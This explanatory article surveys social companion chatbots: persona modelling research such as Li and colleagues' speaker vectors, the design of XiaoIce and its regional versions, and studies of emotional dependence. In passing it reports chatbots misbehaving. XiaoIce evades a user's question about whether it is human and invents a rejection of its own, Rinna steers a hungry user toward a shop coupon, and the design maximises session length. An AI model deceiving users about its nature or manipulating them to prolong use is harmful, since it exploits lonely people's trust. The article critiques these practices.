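# Social chatbots with a consistent identity: persona, companionship and emotional dependence

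## What a social chatbot is and what it means to give it an identity

A social chatbot is a program whose main purpose is conversation or company. A task assistant sets timers, books tables and answers questions, though one program can do both jobs. A companion is a social chatbot, or a general assistant such as ChatGPT, with which someone has a continuing relationship. Developers usually give a social chatbot a stable character, with a name, an age, a way of talking, a way of treating the other person and often a home town or country. Computer scientists work on keeping that character stable, while psychologists study the bonds people form with it. Both efforts raise the question of whether the consistency that makes a chatbot good company also makes people depend on it.

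The easiest way to tell a social chatbot from a task assistant is by how long its conversations are meant to last. In *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, Microsoft researchers Shum, He and Li (2018) proposed judging social chatbots by conversation-turns per session, the average number of turns between user and program in one sitting. They expected one turn from a web search, one to three from a personal assistant, three to seven from a system that handles tasks like travel planning, and ten or more from a social chatbot. In *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, a survey of the field, Gao, Galley and Li (2018) drew the same contrast, saying that developers should reward fewer turns when training a task system and more turns when training a social one. A clear weakness of this measure is that a long session counts as a success whether the person is enjoying the conversation or can't bring themselves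 to stop.

### From ELIZA to ChatGPT

Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966), usually considered the first chatbot, imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what the user typed and turning them back as questions. It had no understanding of the conversation, yet many users believed they were talking to a person. Kenneth Colby's PARRY (1972) also ran on hand-written rules, but it had a personality. It played a paranoid man, and an internal anger level made its replies hostile when it rose. (Shum and colleagues credit PARRY with passing the Turing test, but their only reference for this is a chatbot directory website.)

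Task systems then got most of the attention for decades, up to Apple's Siri in 2011. Microsoft released XiaoIce, the first social chatbot to reach a mass audience, in China in 2014. Replika followed in 2017. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had earlier made a chatbot from a dead friend's text messages. Users can have Replika as a friend for free, or pay to have it as a partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. Character.AI, which opened to the public in 2022, lets users write the characters themselves, with a description, a greeting and sample conversations. The company behind it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

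ChatGPT also appeared in 2022, and with it people began to use general assistants as companions. Estimates of how common this is depend on whether they count messages or people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) reports that 27% of American adult internet users make significant emotional or social use of AI.

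### Los Angeles, Madrid and England

A program with hand-written rules has whatever life story its author gives it, but a program that learns to talk from other people's conversations has no author to give it one. In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), working at Microsoft, trained a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that training adjusts) on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. When asked where it lived now, it answered Los Angeles, but when asked which city it lived in, it said Madrid, and when asked which country, England. It gave its age as 16 under one wording and 18 under another, and said it had studied both psychology and English literature. Some of its answers could just about belong to one person, such as being born in Canada and growing up in Texas, but its answers about where it lived contradicted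 each other.

Li and colleagues list these as separate pairs of question and reply, not as one conversation. The answers are inconsistent because there was no underlying fact for them to match, not because the network lost track of its earlier replies.

The reason lies in how such a network produces text, which is also how today's language models do it. The method is next-word prediction. Given the message and the words of the reply so far, the network assigns a probability to every word it could use next, picks one, and repeats. Training raises the probability of the replies that real people gave. If $m$ is the message, $r$ a reply and $s$ the speaker, what the network learns is roughly

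$$p(r \mid m) = \sum_{s} p(r \mid m, s)\, p(s \mid m).$$

To get the probability of a reply without specifying the speaker, we multiply each speaker's probability of giving that reply by how likely that speaker is to be the one answering, then add up the results.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 6% of the people who answer the first wording of the question live in Los Angeles and 5% in Madrid, and that these figures are reversed for the second wording. A program that always gives the most likely reply will answer Los Angeles to the first and Madrid to the second. Each answer is the best available guess about an unknown speaker, but the two don't describe any one person. The model "averages" over speakers in the sense that it averages their probabilities of giving each reply, then picks the most likely reply.

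Li and colleagues call the result a "consensus response". It also explains why chatbots from that period were dull, since "I don't know" is a plausible reply to nearly any question. Gao and colleagues contrast conversation with machine translation, where a sentence has more or less one meaning to convey. "How old are you?" has as many correct answers as there are ages in the data, and a learning algorithm treats that variety as noise. More data of the same kind would not help, since it would only add more speakers.

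### Persona, social context and grounding

Li and colleagues define a persona as the character that an artificial agent plays in conversation, made up of background facts, a way of using language, and a style of interacting with others. They add that a persona adapts, since an agent may have to show different sides of itself to different people. Persona consistency, the degree to which replies agree with the persona and with one another, therefore can't just mean the same behaviour everywhere. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, allow for this variation by defining a persona as whatever persists across the texts of one speaker, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because persona and situation together predict what they will write.

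A chatbot's situation is the social context that its reply should fit. This includes the speaker's role towards the listener. In the scripts of the television comedy *Friends*, which Li and colleagues used, Ross talks differently to his sister Monica than to Rachel, his on-and-off girlfriend. Region and culture matter too, and leaving a model's region unassigned does not make it neutral. Without any information about speakers, the 2016 network answered that it had eaten fish and chips for dinner, and Li and colleagues noticed an apparent surplus of British users in their data. The situation also includes what the two parties have already told each other. If a user mentioned their mother's funeral last week and the companion now asks how she is, its reply does not fit the situation, even if its personality is consistent.

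Grounding means making replies depend on stated or learned facts about persona and social context, rather than on whatever is most common in the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of an ungrounded system that is asked about tomorrow's weather. It will produce "sunny" or "rainy", both of which have the right form for an answer, but it has no basis for choosing between them. The same problem arises when a chatbot is asked about its home town.

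### Where a persona can sit in a language model

Developers can supply the missing speaker at several points. In 2016, Li and colleagues did so with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word or a person. Networks already learned embeddings for words, giving similar embeddings to words that people use in similar ways. Li and colleagues added an embedding for each Twitter user and fed it into the network at every step of the reply, which restored the speaker $s$ to the formula.

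Developers first pre-train today's large language models to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune the models on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which adjusts the same internal numbers. For general assistants, they use dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and strengthen the replies they prefer. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, suggest seeing the result as a character. On their account, pre-training teaches a model to simulate a great many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it does make sense of some odd behaviour. For example, a Claude model in charge of a vending-machine business once offered to deliver a customer's order in person, in a navy blazer and red tie,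 which fits the idea that the model can still simulate the human speakers it learned from in pre-training.

A cheaper method is the system prompt, a text the developer places before the conversation and the user normally does not see. It might give the chatbot's name as Mina, her age as 24 and her home as Busan, and ask for a teasing tone. The prompt changes none of the model's internal numbers, but it leaves most details about Mina unspecified. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026), which studies models as stand-ins for human users, points out that a short list of traits fits a huge number of people. If the model is run twice, Mina may have a sister in one conversation and be an only child in the next. Kang and colleagues explain that the model has generated a different person who fits the description, which they don't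 regard as an error. Their remedy is to add each new fact to the text the model receives from then on, or to begin with a long life story.

Lastly, researchers can examine a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three language models play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. The averages differed most along a direction with bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was close to the consultants' end. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes similar patterns of activity that control particular character traits. Researchers can use such measurements to track persona drift, the gradual departure from the assigned persona as a conversation gets longer. Lu and colleagues found that emotionally vulnerable users often triggered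 this drift, which is a problem for software that people turn to when they are lonely.

### Emotional dependence and the studies that look for it

A person is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they rely on it for comfort or to manage their feelings, and would be distressed to lose it or find it hard to cut back. Heavy use alone isn't dependence, since someone can talk to Replika every night and not be upset when the service goes down. Researchers measure dependence in different ways, so two studies that both report it may not have found the same thing.

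Shum and colleagues state as a design principle that a chatbot should have a consistent personality, because this makes it more predictable and easier to trust, and so helps an emotional connection form. The available types of study differ greatly in how well they can test whether that connection then causes dependence.

The strongest evidence on this point comes from a randomised experiment. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, with the one-day group as the comparison. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference between them is probably due to the longer break. The two-week group ended up less lonely than the comparison group, and the difference was still there two weeks after they had gone back to AI. They also spent more time socialising.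 This fits social displacement, the hypothesis that time and attention given to a chatbot come out of contact with people. But 84.4% of the participants mainly used AI for productivity, so the result does not transfer directly to companions. Experiments are also limited more generally because researchers cannot randomly assign people to a three-year relationship.

A one-time survey asks many people about their chatbot use and their feelings. If heavy users turn out to be lonelier, the chatbot may have made them lonely, lonely people may have sought out the chatbot, or something else, such as a divorce, may have caused both. In a follow-up study, researchers question the same people again after weeks or months, so they can check whether heavy use comes before or after a rise in loneliness. Even then, an event like a divorce could still have caused both.

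Conversation records show what people and chatbots wrote, without relying on memory. They are the best evidence of how a program responds when, for example, a user declares love for it, but on their own they seldom show how the user's life went afterwards. In interviews, people explain what a companion means to them and why they stay. Their answers can suggest causes worth testing, but a few dozen volunteers cannot show how common an experience is. A case report, from a clinic or a court file, describes one person in detail. It can establish what happened and in what order, but rarely that it would not have happened without the chatbot.

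Surveys and follow-up studies often give their results as standardised coefficients, which allow comparison between questionnaires with different scales. If the outcome changes by $b$ points for each unit of the predictor, then

$$\beta = b \cdot \frac{s_x}{s_y},$$

where $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations of predictor and outcome, that is, how widely people typically spread around the average. Say that each extra daily hour with a chatbot goes with half a point more on a loneliness scale, that use has a standard deviation of two hours and loneliness one of ten points. Then $\beta$ is 0.10: someone one standard deviation above average in use scores a tenth of a standard deviation higher in loneliness. With bell-shaped scores that is a move from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, which is small for one person but can matter across millions. In an experiment the predictor is just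 which group someone was in, so researchers usually standardise only the outcome, and the coefficient is the gap between the groups. Authors also write $\beta$ for coefficients in raw units, so it pays to check which kind a paper reports.

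## The published design of XiaoIce and its regional versions

Microsoft's papers on XiaoIce are the fullest public account of how a company designed a widely used companion chatbot. The most detailed of them, *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018), gives the main goal as a companion with which users form long-term emotional connections. It reports 660 million "active users" by July 2018, but the term refers to subscribers, some of whom may have tried XiaoIce once and never come back. Microsoft made the business a separate company in 2020, and its main app has since closed.

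### Choosing an 18-year-old girl

To choose a persona for China, the team collected the conversations of millions of people and labelled each person's persona as "desired" or not, depending on whether their messages contained swearing, bullying, inappropriate requests and the like. Most of the "desired" users were young women, so the team made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who is reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny, and who doesn't show off her knowledge.

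This inference is odd because the labels show who is polite, not whom people would like to talk to. The result also depends on who was in the data. If young women wrote most of the conversations, they would make up most of the polite users even if they were no politer than anyone else. Zhou and colleagues don't give the breakdown that would settle this.

XiaoIce's age was partly a matter of publicity. According to Spencer (2018), in *Much more than a chatbot*, a feature on Microsoft's own news site, the character was originally going to be 16. Its creators raised the age to 18 when it began taking on "jobs", and fans later voted that it should stay 18 forever. Shum and colleagues (2018) give its age as 19. When a user asked XiaoIce whether it had been 18 last year too, it replied that it had wished to stay 18 forever and the wish had come true. Zhou and colleagues print this exchange next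 to the conflicting ages that Li and colleagues' 2016 network gave.

Spencer reports that the team at first threw away data from requests for facts or simple tasks and kept data that would help build a personality. Some users disliked the result, but others stayed and began treating XiaoIce as a friend.

### Rinna, Zo and Ruuh

Zhou and colleagues say they designed different personas for different regions because cultures differ. They explain only the choice of the Chinese persona in detail, but other sources cover some of the rest.

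Rinna appeared on the Japanese messaging service Line in 2015 as a high-school girl. Kei Sawada, who works at the company that took Rinna over from Microsoft, explains the choice of persona in a Japanese-language article, 沢田 (2021), *一般ユーザとの雑談会話のための AI チャットボット*. He writes that people in Japan see high-school girls as a source of new trends and slang, and as able to chat with any generation. The slang also had a technical use, because an unnatural reply is less jarring from someone known for odd expressions. The developers never showed Rinna's face, and they presented a software improvement as her graduation from high school.

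The Japan Times (2015) reported that more than 280,000 people had added Rinna as a "friend" within about two weeks, and that some users declared their love. Sawada doesn't discuss those who declared their love when explaining the schoolgirl persona.

Zo, the American version, came out in December 2016, some months after Microsoft had to withdraw an earlier chatbot, Tay. eWeek's *Microsoft Gives Social AI Chatbots Another Go With Zo* (2016) describes a more cautious launch. Zo started only on the messaging app Kik, whereas Tay had launched on Twitter and three other services.

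Microsoft ran an experiment before settling on a character for India. In *How do you want your chatbot?*, Medhi Thies, Menon and colleagues (2017) had 14 people in Bangalore chat for 10 to 12 minutes with each of three supposed chatbots. A writer on the team typed all the replies. Maya was witty and useful, Ada was flirtatious, and Evi was a sympathetic listener who was "always there for you". Ten people preferred Maya, three Ada and one Evi. One participant found Evi so caring that she resembled a stereotypical Indian "Aunty", and another said he already had friends and wanted a bot to add something to his life.

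Some participants thought they might confide in a chatbot once they trusted it, but a ten-minute test can't show whether they would. Medhi Thies and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was also small and mostly male. They don't name the chatbot they were building, but it was very probably Ruuh, which Microsoft launched in India in 2017. At least one person worked on both Ruuh and the study.

Ruuh's persona is a 21-year-old woman who loves Bollywood and cricket and is "a feminist at heart", according to the Indian news site The Quint. Its developers wanted it to be the trusted friend of every young Indian. To do this, it had to handle slang and messages that mix English and another language, Chinnakotla and Agrawal (2018) explain in *Lessons from Building a Large-scale Commercial IR-based Chatbot for an Emerging Market*. Damani, Raviprakash and colleagues (2018) write in *Ruuh* that the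 chatbot's replies came from a collection of tweets and the responses to them. They rank candidate replies by relevance and don't mention checking whether a reply fits the persona.

All four characters were young and female, and they differed by region more in slang, interests and manner. Medhi Thies and colleagues did not test a male character in the Indian study. They say they chose a female character to match XiaoIce, Rinna and Zo, so the politeness of Chinese users may have indirectly influenced the choice.

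### How XiaoIce answered a question about Ashin

XiaoIce had a check for persona, which Zhou and colleagues illustrate with a conversation with a man who is nervous about a singing competition. XiaoIce tells him that its idol is Ashin, the singer of the band Mayday. When he later remarks, "You like Ashin that much, huh?", XiaoIce asks whether he doesn't like Ashin.

The program first rewrites the user's message so that it makes sense on its own, because later stages use it to search a database. This message already names Ashin, but the next ones depend on context. "I don't like him, neither dislike him" becomes a sentence about Ashin. When XiaoIce offers to send a song, the user's "Okay", which would find nothing useful in a search, becomes "Okay, send The Time Machine".

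The program then fills in two lists, which Zhou and colleagues call empathy vectors. The query empathy vector describes the user and his message. The response empathy vector describes XiaoIce and the kind of reply it should give. For the remark about Ashin they look like this:

| | User | XiaoIce |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | music, Ashin | music, Ashin |
| Intent | request | inform |
| Feeling | sad and nervous, now neutral | happy |
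| Opinion | neutral | positive |
| Age | 25 | 18 |
| Gender | male | female |
| Interests | singing, music | music, games, films, singing |
| Occupation | salesman | AI chatbot |
| Personality | quiet, serious | reliable, sympathetic, affectionate |

Classifiers, programs that sort messages into categories, identify the user's topic, intent, feeling and opinion. The team trained them on 10,000 hand-labelled conversations. The user's age and other details come from a stored profile. For XiaoIce, hand-written rules set the first four rows to suit the user's message. The other five rows are the persona, which comes from a fixed profile and is the same for every user.

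A neural network based on Li and colleagues' speaker-addressee model uses both lists to write possible replies. It first combines them:

$$\mathbf{v} = \sigma\left(W_Q^{\top}\mathbf{e}_Q + W_R^{\top}\mathbf{e}_R\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_Q$ is the user's list and $\mathbf{e}_R$ is XiaoIce's, both written as numbers. $W_Q$ and $W_R$ are grids of weights that the network learns in training, which determine how much each entry counts. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, converts any number to one between 0 and 1.

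Suppose, with invented figures, that the user's list contributes 1.2 to one position in $\mathbf{v}$ and XiaoIce's contributes −0.4. The sum is 0.8, which the sigmoid turns into 0.69. If a different user's list contributes −1.2, the sum is −1.6 and the result is 0.17. XiaoIce's contribution is the same in both cases, but the network receives a different $\mathbf{v}$ and can write a different reply. It receives $\mathbf{v}$ again before every word, so the influence of the two lists doesn't fade as the reply gets longer. The formula has no term for the history between the user and XiaoIce, which can affect the network's reply only through the rewritten message and whatever the user's profile has recorded.

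The network produces up to 20 candidate replies. The program also retrieves up to 400 from a database of messages and the replies they received, and up to 400 sentences from sources such as lectures and news articles. The team had already computed an empathy vector for each reply in these databases and deleted replies that didn't fit the persona. A ranking program scores all the candidates on how well they follow from the message and the conversation, and on how closely their empathy vectors match the one XiaoIce is supposed to have. The program then picks one at random from those that score above a threshold.

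The persona is therefore an input to the network, a filter on the databases and part of the ranking, but it doesn't determine the result. In the Ashin example, the intended reply was "inform", but XiaoIce sent a question.

The formula belongs to the network, which was the weaker part of the system when used alone. Human judges rated replies from 0 to 2. The network's replies averaged 0.40, with two-thirds getting a zero, while replies from the database of past conversations averaged 0.87. Using both raised the average to 1.09, mainly because the network could produce replies on topics the database didn't cover.

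### Twenty-three turns per session

Zhou and colleagues built XiaoIce to maximise expected conversation-turns per session, the measure that Shum and colleagues had proposed for social chatbots. They describe a conversation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of sequential choices. At each turn the program observes the state of the conversation, chooses an action, receives a reward and observes the new state. A top-level policy first picks a skill, such as general chat, music or booking tickets, and that skill then picks the reply. The best policy has the highest expected reward, which here means the longest conversations on average.

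XiaoIce didn't really calculate such a policy. The top level was a set of triggers, some of them simple keyword rules, and the team improved the system by trying out changes on users and keeping those that worked by the model's definition. Zhou and colleagues say it has yet to be proved that a single mathematical framework would help.

XiaoIce did very well by that definition. Its average conversation grew from 5 turns in the first version to 23 in the fourth, released in 2016, and the average was still 23 two years later. Conversations between humans averaged 9 turns in the team's own user study.

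A chatbot can prolong a conversation without being good company, for instance by repeatedly asking what the user means. Zhou and colleagues reply to this objection that they average session length over millions of users and periods of one to six months. Such a trick lengthens the current session, but people get bored and don't return. A useful skill shortens the session by finishing a task quickly, but it gives people a reason to come back.

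The argument is reasonable for annoying tricks, but the average has to be read alongside a second number. If half of all users have sessions of 10 turns, half have sessions of 40, and everyone has the same number of sessions, the average is 25. It rises to 40 if the first group gets bored and leaves. The team also tracks the number of active users, which would show this loss if "active" means more than having subscribed. Neither number would reveal a problem if people found the chatbot hard to stop using, because both would go up.

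After the team added the empathy vectors and the classifiers behind them, the number of active users on the social network Weibo rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months, but turns per session did not change significantly. Zhou and colleagues call this an A/B test, which normally means comparing users who get a new feature with similar users who don't. But they give only figures from before and after the change, so we can't tell how much of the growth would have happened anyway. If the module did strengthen people's emotional connection to XiaoIce, as the team believes, there was no significant increase in turns per session, the measure they were maximising.

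They also published the longest sessions on record:

| Chatbot | Country | Turns | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiaoIce | China | 7,151 | 29 hours 33 minutes |
| Zo | US | 2,791 | 23 hours 43 minutes |
| Rinna | Japan | 2,418 | 17 hours 7 minutes |

The record Chinese session lasted 29 hours and averaged a turn every 15 seconds. The team checked that the user was a person, not another bot. Shum and colleagues say that such sessions "demonstrate the value of XiaoIce to users in their daily lives". Zhou and colleagues sound more worried, and mention a 30-minute timeout that forces people to take short breaks for their health. They don't explain how a session could last 29 hours with this timeout. Perhaps the timeout was added later, or a short break didn't count as ending a session.

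### Replies from old conversations

By 2018, 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations. This helps keep the persona consistent, because a line XiaoIce has used before has probably already passed the persona filter. But a system that learns mostly from its own records can also keep repeating its faults. The feedback was most direct for comments on users' photographs, where the team automatically rated old comments by how often users had responded to them and then trained the program on those ratings. The program therefore learned to produce comments like those that had drawn responses, whatever the reason users had responded.

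Reusing old lines doesn't guarantee that they agree with each other either. "I love spicy food" and "I can't stand spicy food" could both pass a filter that checks whether a line fits the age, interests and personality of a cheerful 18-year-old. Shum and colleagues list inconsistent personality in long conversations as XiaoIce's main technical limitation. 沢田 describes the same problem in Rinna in 2021, by which time its developers were fine-tuning a large pre-trained model. A few hundred to a few thousand examples were enough to reproduce a character's tone of voice, but the character might still say it liked something and later say it disliked it.

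Zhou and colleagues illustrate XiaoIce's consistency with a few sample answers about its age, but they don't report how often it contradicted itself. Microsoft believed that a consistent personality builds trust, but without that figure, its published results can't show whether users who talked to a more consistent XiaoIce became more attached to it.

### Good company or more turns

The examples Microsoft used to train the ranking program show how easily engagement can be used as a proxy for users' welfare. Raters gave 0 to replies likely to end the conversation, 1 to replies likely to keep it going, and 2 to empathetic replies likely to drive it forward. When a user had a stomach ache, "Have you been drinking hot water?" got a 1, while "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" got a 2. On this scale, a reply that sent the user to a doctor, and so ended the chat, would risk a 0. One example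 doesn't prove much, though, and distracting someone can be kind.

Something similar happens in the Ashin conversation, where the user says he is bored and then that he is going to bed. Zhou and colleagues cite these remarks as signs that he was about to leave, and say this is why XiaoIce moved on to a new topic, the song. However, XiaoIce had told him to go ahead and sleep, and he brought Ashin up again himself. Later research has looked directly at whether companion chatbots press people to stay.

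A chatbot's bond with a user can also help sell things. When a user told Rinna he was hungry, it recommended a biscuit, chatted for a few more turns and then got him to ask for a grocery shop's coupon. Shum and colleagues report that Rinna turned more people into buyers than ordinary coupon or advertising campaigns did. Within weeks of Rinna's launch, The Japan Times reported that Microsoft hoped to help businesses engage with Line's more than 200 million users.

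Zhou and colleagues also discuss the dangers. They say users should control who sees the intimate things XiaoIce learns about them. They ask whether a user should stay in control if she is isolating herself by talking only to XiaoIce, and answer that the system may step in when someone is at risk of harm. For example, it can suggest going to bed to someone who starts a long session at 2 a.m. They also worry that XiaoIce's personality is "perfect" in a way no human's is, which could give people unrealistic expectations and leave them addicted after very long use. They propose making clear that XiaoIce is a machine, can never replace a human companion and should help people connect with one another.

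The conversation Zhou and colleagues use to showcase XiaoIce doesn't follow this advice. A new user asks XiaoIce whether it is human, and it replies that he will find out by chatting more. When he asks if it is a chatbot, it says "So what?" and promises not to be cold to him. Nine weeks later he tells it that a woman has turned him down, and XiaoIce claims that someone rejected it that day too. By then, they write, it had become his preferred choice when he needed someone to talk to. They present this as a success, and it may have been one, but they report nothing about his friendships or his mood outside the chat.

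### Mikasa and Valentine

More recent companions run on large language models, and public accounts of their design can be much less detailed. *Mikasa* (Ueno, 2026) is a detailed account by an individual researcher of a companion she built on an OpenAI model, with the persona of a stage actor in his mid-forties. His age, profession and values don't change at the user's request, and he is fixed from the start as the user's "partner", a word that she says implies neither exclusivity nor obligation. Users can read and delete what the program has stored about them.

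Ueno argues that companions often lose people because their personality shifts to suit each message, so users have to keep working out who they are talking to. She proposes a stable character instead, drawing on the Japanese fan culture of *oshi*, in which people support a performer or character for years without expecting to have them to themselves. She hopes such a character will hold people's interest without making them dependent, which is close to the opposite of the fear that consistency breeds dependence. Her small exploratory evaluation doesn't test this. Users said little about the character and mostly talked about things like how natural the conversation felt. Ueno infers that a coherent character shaped their experience without their noticing, but it may simply have mattered little to them.

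Ueno also examines a commercial companion, Valentine, a male character in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. She finds a polished animated figure whose job, daily life and values are largely unspecified, and a numerical affinity score that rises or falls for reasons that are often unclear. Unlike XiaoIce's turn count, this score rates the relationship itself. As an outsider, Ueno can't tell what xAI is trying to maximise, or whether anyone there checks how a rising score affects users.

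## Learning who is speaking, to whom and from where

XiaoIce's developers wrote its profile, but the network that generated some of its replies came from research by Li and colleagues, who wanted a program to learn identities from public conversation. It had to do this without labels, because marking which users were young, British or studying business would have been far too expensive for a collection of this size. Li and colleagues modelled the speaker first and then the speaker's relationship to the person addressed. A team at the social app Yik Yak soon added location.

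### A vector for each speaker

In the Speaker Model, every Twitter user has a vector, which is another name for an embedding. At each word of a reply, the network uses it to update a running summary of the conversation:

$$h_t = \mathrm{LSTM}(h_{t-1},\ e_t,\ v_i)$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the summary so far, $e_t$ is the embedding of the latest word and $v_i$ is the vector of speaker $i$. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a type of network that learns what to keep in the summary and what to drop. The network uses $h_t$ to calculate a probability for every word it could write next.

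The vectors start as random numbers. When the network gives too low a probability to a word that a user wrote, training slightly adjusts both the network and that user's vector to make the word more likely. Users who reply in similar ways therefore end up with similar vectors.

This lets the network answer questions that a user never answered in the training data. Suppose that Rob sounds British and his vector is close to those of people who often mention England. Nobody in the data asks Rob where he lives, but someone asks a user with a similar vector, who says England. Training then strengthens the link between that user's vector and the answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the link adds twice the first number of a speaker's vector to the score for "England". If that number is 0.9 for the other user and 0.8 for Rob, Rob's score rises by 1.6, which multiplies the odds of "England"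 against any unaffected word by $e^{1.6}$, or about 5. For an American user whose first number is −0.7, the odds fall to about a quarter of their previous value.

The answer is still a guess, since Rob may have moved to Texas years ago. It is useful here to infer what we don't know about someone from what similar people say, but stereotypes work the same way.

### What the scores measured

The Twitter data came from 74,003 people who had replied at least 60 times in six months, and contained 24.7 million short exchanges. (That is 334 exchanges per person, which doesn't fit the reported average of 92 turns. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

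Their main measure was perplexity, which shows how well a network predicts the words people really wrote:

$$\mathrm{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(w_t)\right)$$

where $p(w_t)$ is the probability the network gave to the $t$-th of $N$ words. A perplexity of 47.2 means that the network was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 47.2 equally likely words. Speaker vectors reduced it to 42.2, which raises the typical probability of the correct word from 2.1% to 2.4%. That shows the vectors contain something about the speakers, but it could be a fondness for "haha" as easily as a home town.

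The other automatic measure, BLEU, counts how many short word sequences a generated reply shares with the real one. It rose from 0.92% to 1.12%. Scores this low are normal because most good replies use different words from the real one. On another Twitter collection, with up to ten real replies to compare against, human replies scored 6.08% and Li and colleagues' network without speaker vectors scored 5.82%. The comparison isn't exact, because the human replies had one fewer reply to match. Still, BLEU barely separates people from a network with no identity, so it isn't much use for judging whether a persona holds together.

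Li and colleagues therefore tested consistency directly. They wrote 24 pairs of questions whose answers should agree, such as "Are you vegan or vegetarian?" and "Do you eat beef?", and generated answers for 20 speakers per pair. Five judges compared each pair of answers with a pair from the network without vectors. When ties are left out, the judges found the Speaker Model at least somewhat more consistent in 56.7% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. They rated the Speaker Model clearly more consistent in 6.1% of cases and the other network clearly more consistent in 1.6%. Li and colleagues describe their gains as "not spectacular".

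The judges also had no way of knowing the real users, so they could rate only whether the answers agreed with each other. A vector that gave a user a false but consistent identity would have scored well. In the printed examples, one user is always an 18-year-old business student in London. Another lives in Jakarta but comes from England and has two different ages. The network had earlier placed one speaker in Los Angeles, Madrid and England, and it could now keep some speakers in one place some of the time.

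### Ross, Monica and Chandler

To let a character like Ross in *Friends* talk differently to Monica and to Rachel, the Speaker-Addressee Model combines the vectors of speaker $i$ and listener $j$:

$$V_{i,j} = \tanh(W_1 v_i + W_2 v_j)$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are grids of learned weights, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. $V_{i,j}$ replaces $v_i$ at every step of the reply. Because the two grids differ, the result for Ross talking to Rachel differs from the result for Rachel talking to Ross. For two people who never talk to each other in the data, the model can use what it learned from a similar pair who do.

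The Twitter data identified only the person replying, so Li and colleagues tested this model on scripts from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. The 69,565 turns for 13 characters were too few for the network to learn English, so they first trained it on more than 60 million lines of film subtitles. Perplexity was 27.3 without vectors, 25.4 with a vector for the speaker, and 25.0 with vectors for both speaker and listener. Adding the listener raised BLEU only from 1.82% to 1.83%. They suspect the set of scripts was too small to show how characters treat one another.

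Some of the sample replies fit the listener. When Monica, his wife in the later series, asks "Do you love me?", Chandler says he does and wants to marry her. But he also tells Rachel and Ross "Of course I love you", which is close to the reply the network without vectors gives everyone.

The formula also handles role poorly because it has no term for a relationship such as "sister" or "wife". Monica is Ross's sister and Chandler's wife, but she contributes the same $W_2 v_{\text{Monica}}$ to the sum in both cases. The tanh and the later layers can still produce different dialogue for the two pairs, but the network has to learn the difference from lines spoken between those pairs or similar ones. This means a developer can't simply change a companion's role from friend to older brother.

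### Replies by city

On Yik Yak, people posted anonymously to others within about five miles. In *Soc2Seq*, Bhatia, Gavaldà and Einolghozati (2017) used 10 million pairs of posts and replies from the app to build a network that suggested replies. They gave each place a vector with separate parts for its county, city and country. If few people had posted from Queens, the network could still use the parts for New York and the United States.

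Adding location lowered perplexity from 77.2 to 72.7, but adding vectors for individual users raised it to as much as 80.7. Bhatia and colleagues blame a lack of data per person: they had about 1,000 pairs for each of 10,000 locations but only 100 for each of 100,000 users. Li and colleagues' users had about as few turns on average, but each had at least 60, and Bhatia and colleagues mention no such minimum. Anonymous users may also reveal less about themselves.

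Their best results came from a social graph, a map of who had liked and commented on whose posts. Users with similar connections got similar vectors, regardless of what they had written. Further training on conversations then lowered perplexity to 70.9.

The sample replies show what the network had learned about places:

| City | Reply to an invitation to watch Netflix | Reply to "I am feeling lonely and depressed" |
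|---|---|---|
| New York | "Daredevil is lit !!!" | "Lets party." |
| Los Angeles | "Lets go for House of Cards." | "Find a date dude." |
| San Francisco | "orange is the new black" | "we are there op" |
| London | "GOT" | "I think of you as friend" |
| Atlanta | "netflix and chill" | "Are you a girl?" |

Bhatia and colleagues take the Netflix replies as a sign that *Daredevil* is popular in New York and *Game of Thrones* in London, but one generated reply per city is weak evidence for that. The replies to the lonely user read like jokes about each city. The San Francisco and London replies are kind, but Atlanta's would be a terrible thing for a companion to say.

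A location vector narrows the set of speakers the network averages over, but the network still averages. If 3% of Atlanta users would answer a lonely post with "Are you a girl?", 2% would offer to talk, and the rest would each write something different, a program that always gives the most likely reply would ask "Are you a girl?" every time. It would treat a habit of 3% of users as typical of Atlanta, based only on people there who used Yik Yak.

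### Personas that someone can write down

Both projects could only give a chatbot an identity that was already in their data. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot called Mina, aged 24, from Busan, with a teasing manner. Nobody knows which numbers in a speaker vector represent "Busan" or "teasing", so the developer needs dozens of replies from a real person who fits that description, or at least a record of whose posts that person likes. Li and colleagues said their ultimate goal was to be able to start from the profile of a person not known in advance.

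Developers can now give a large language model a profile in plain words, including a role and a region. The template in *HiCAP* (2026), a method for adapting dialogue to culture, has slots for a culture (such as "Japanese"), a cultural norm ("values politeness"), a role ("friend") and a level of formality.

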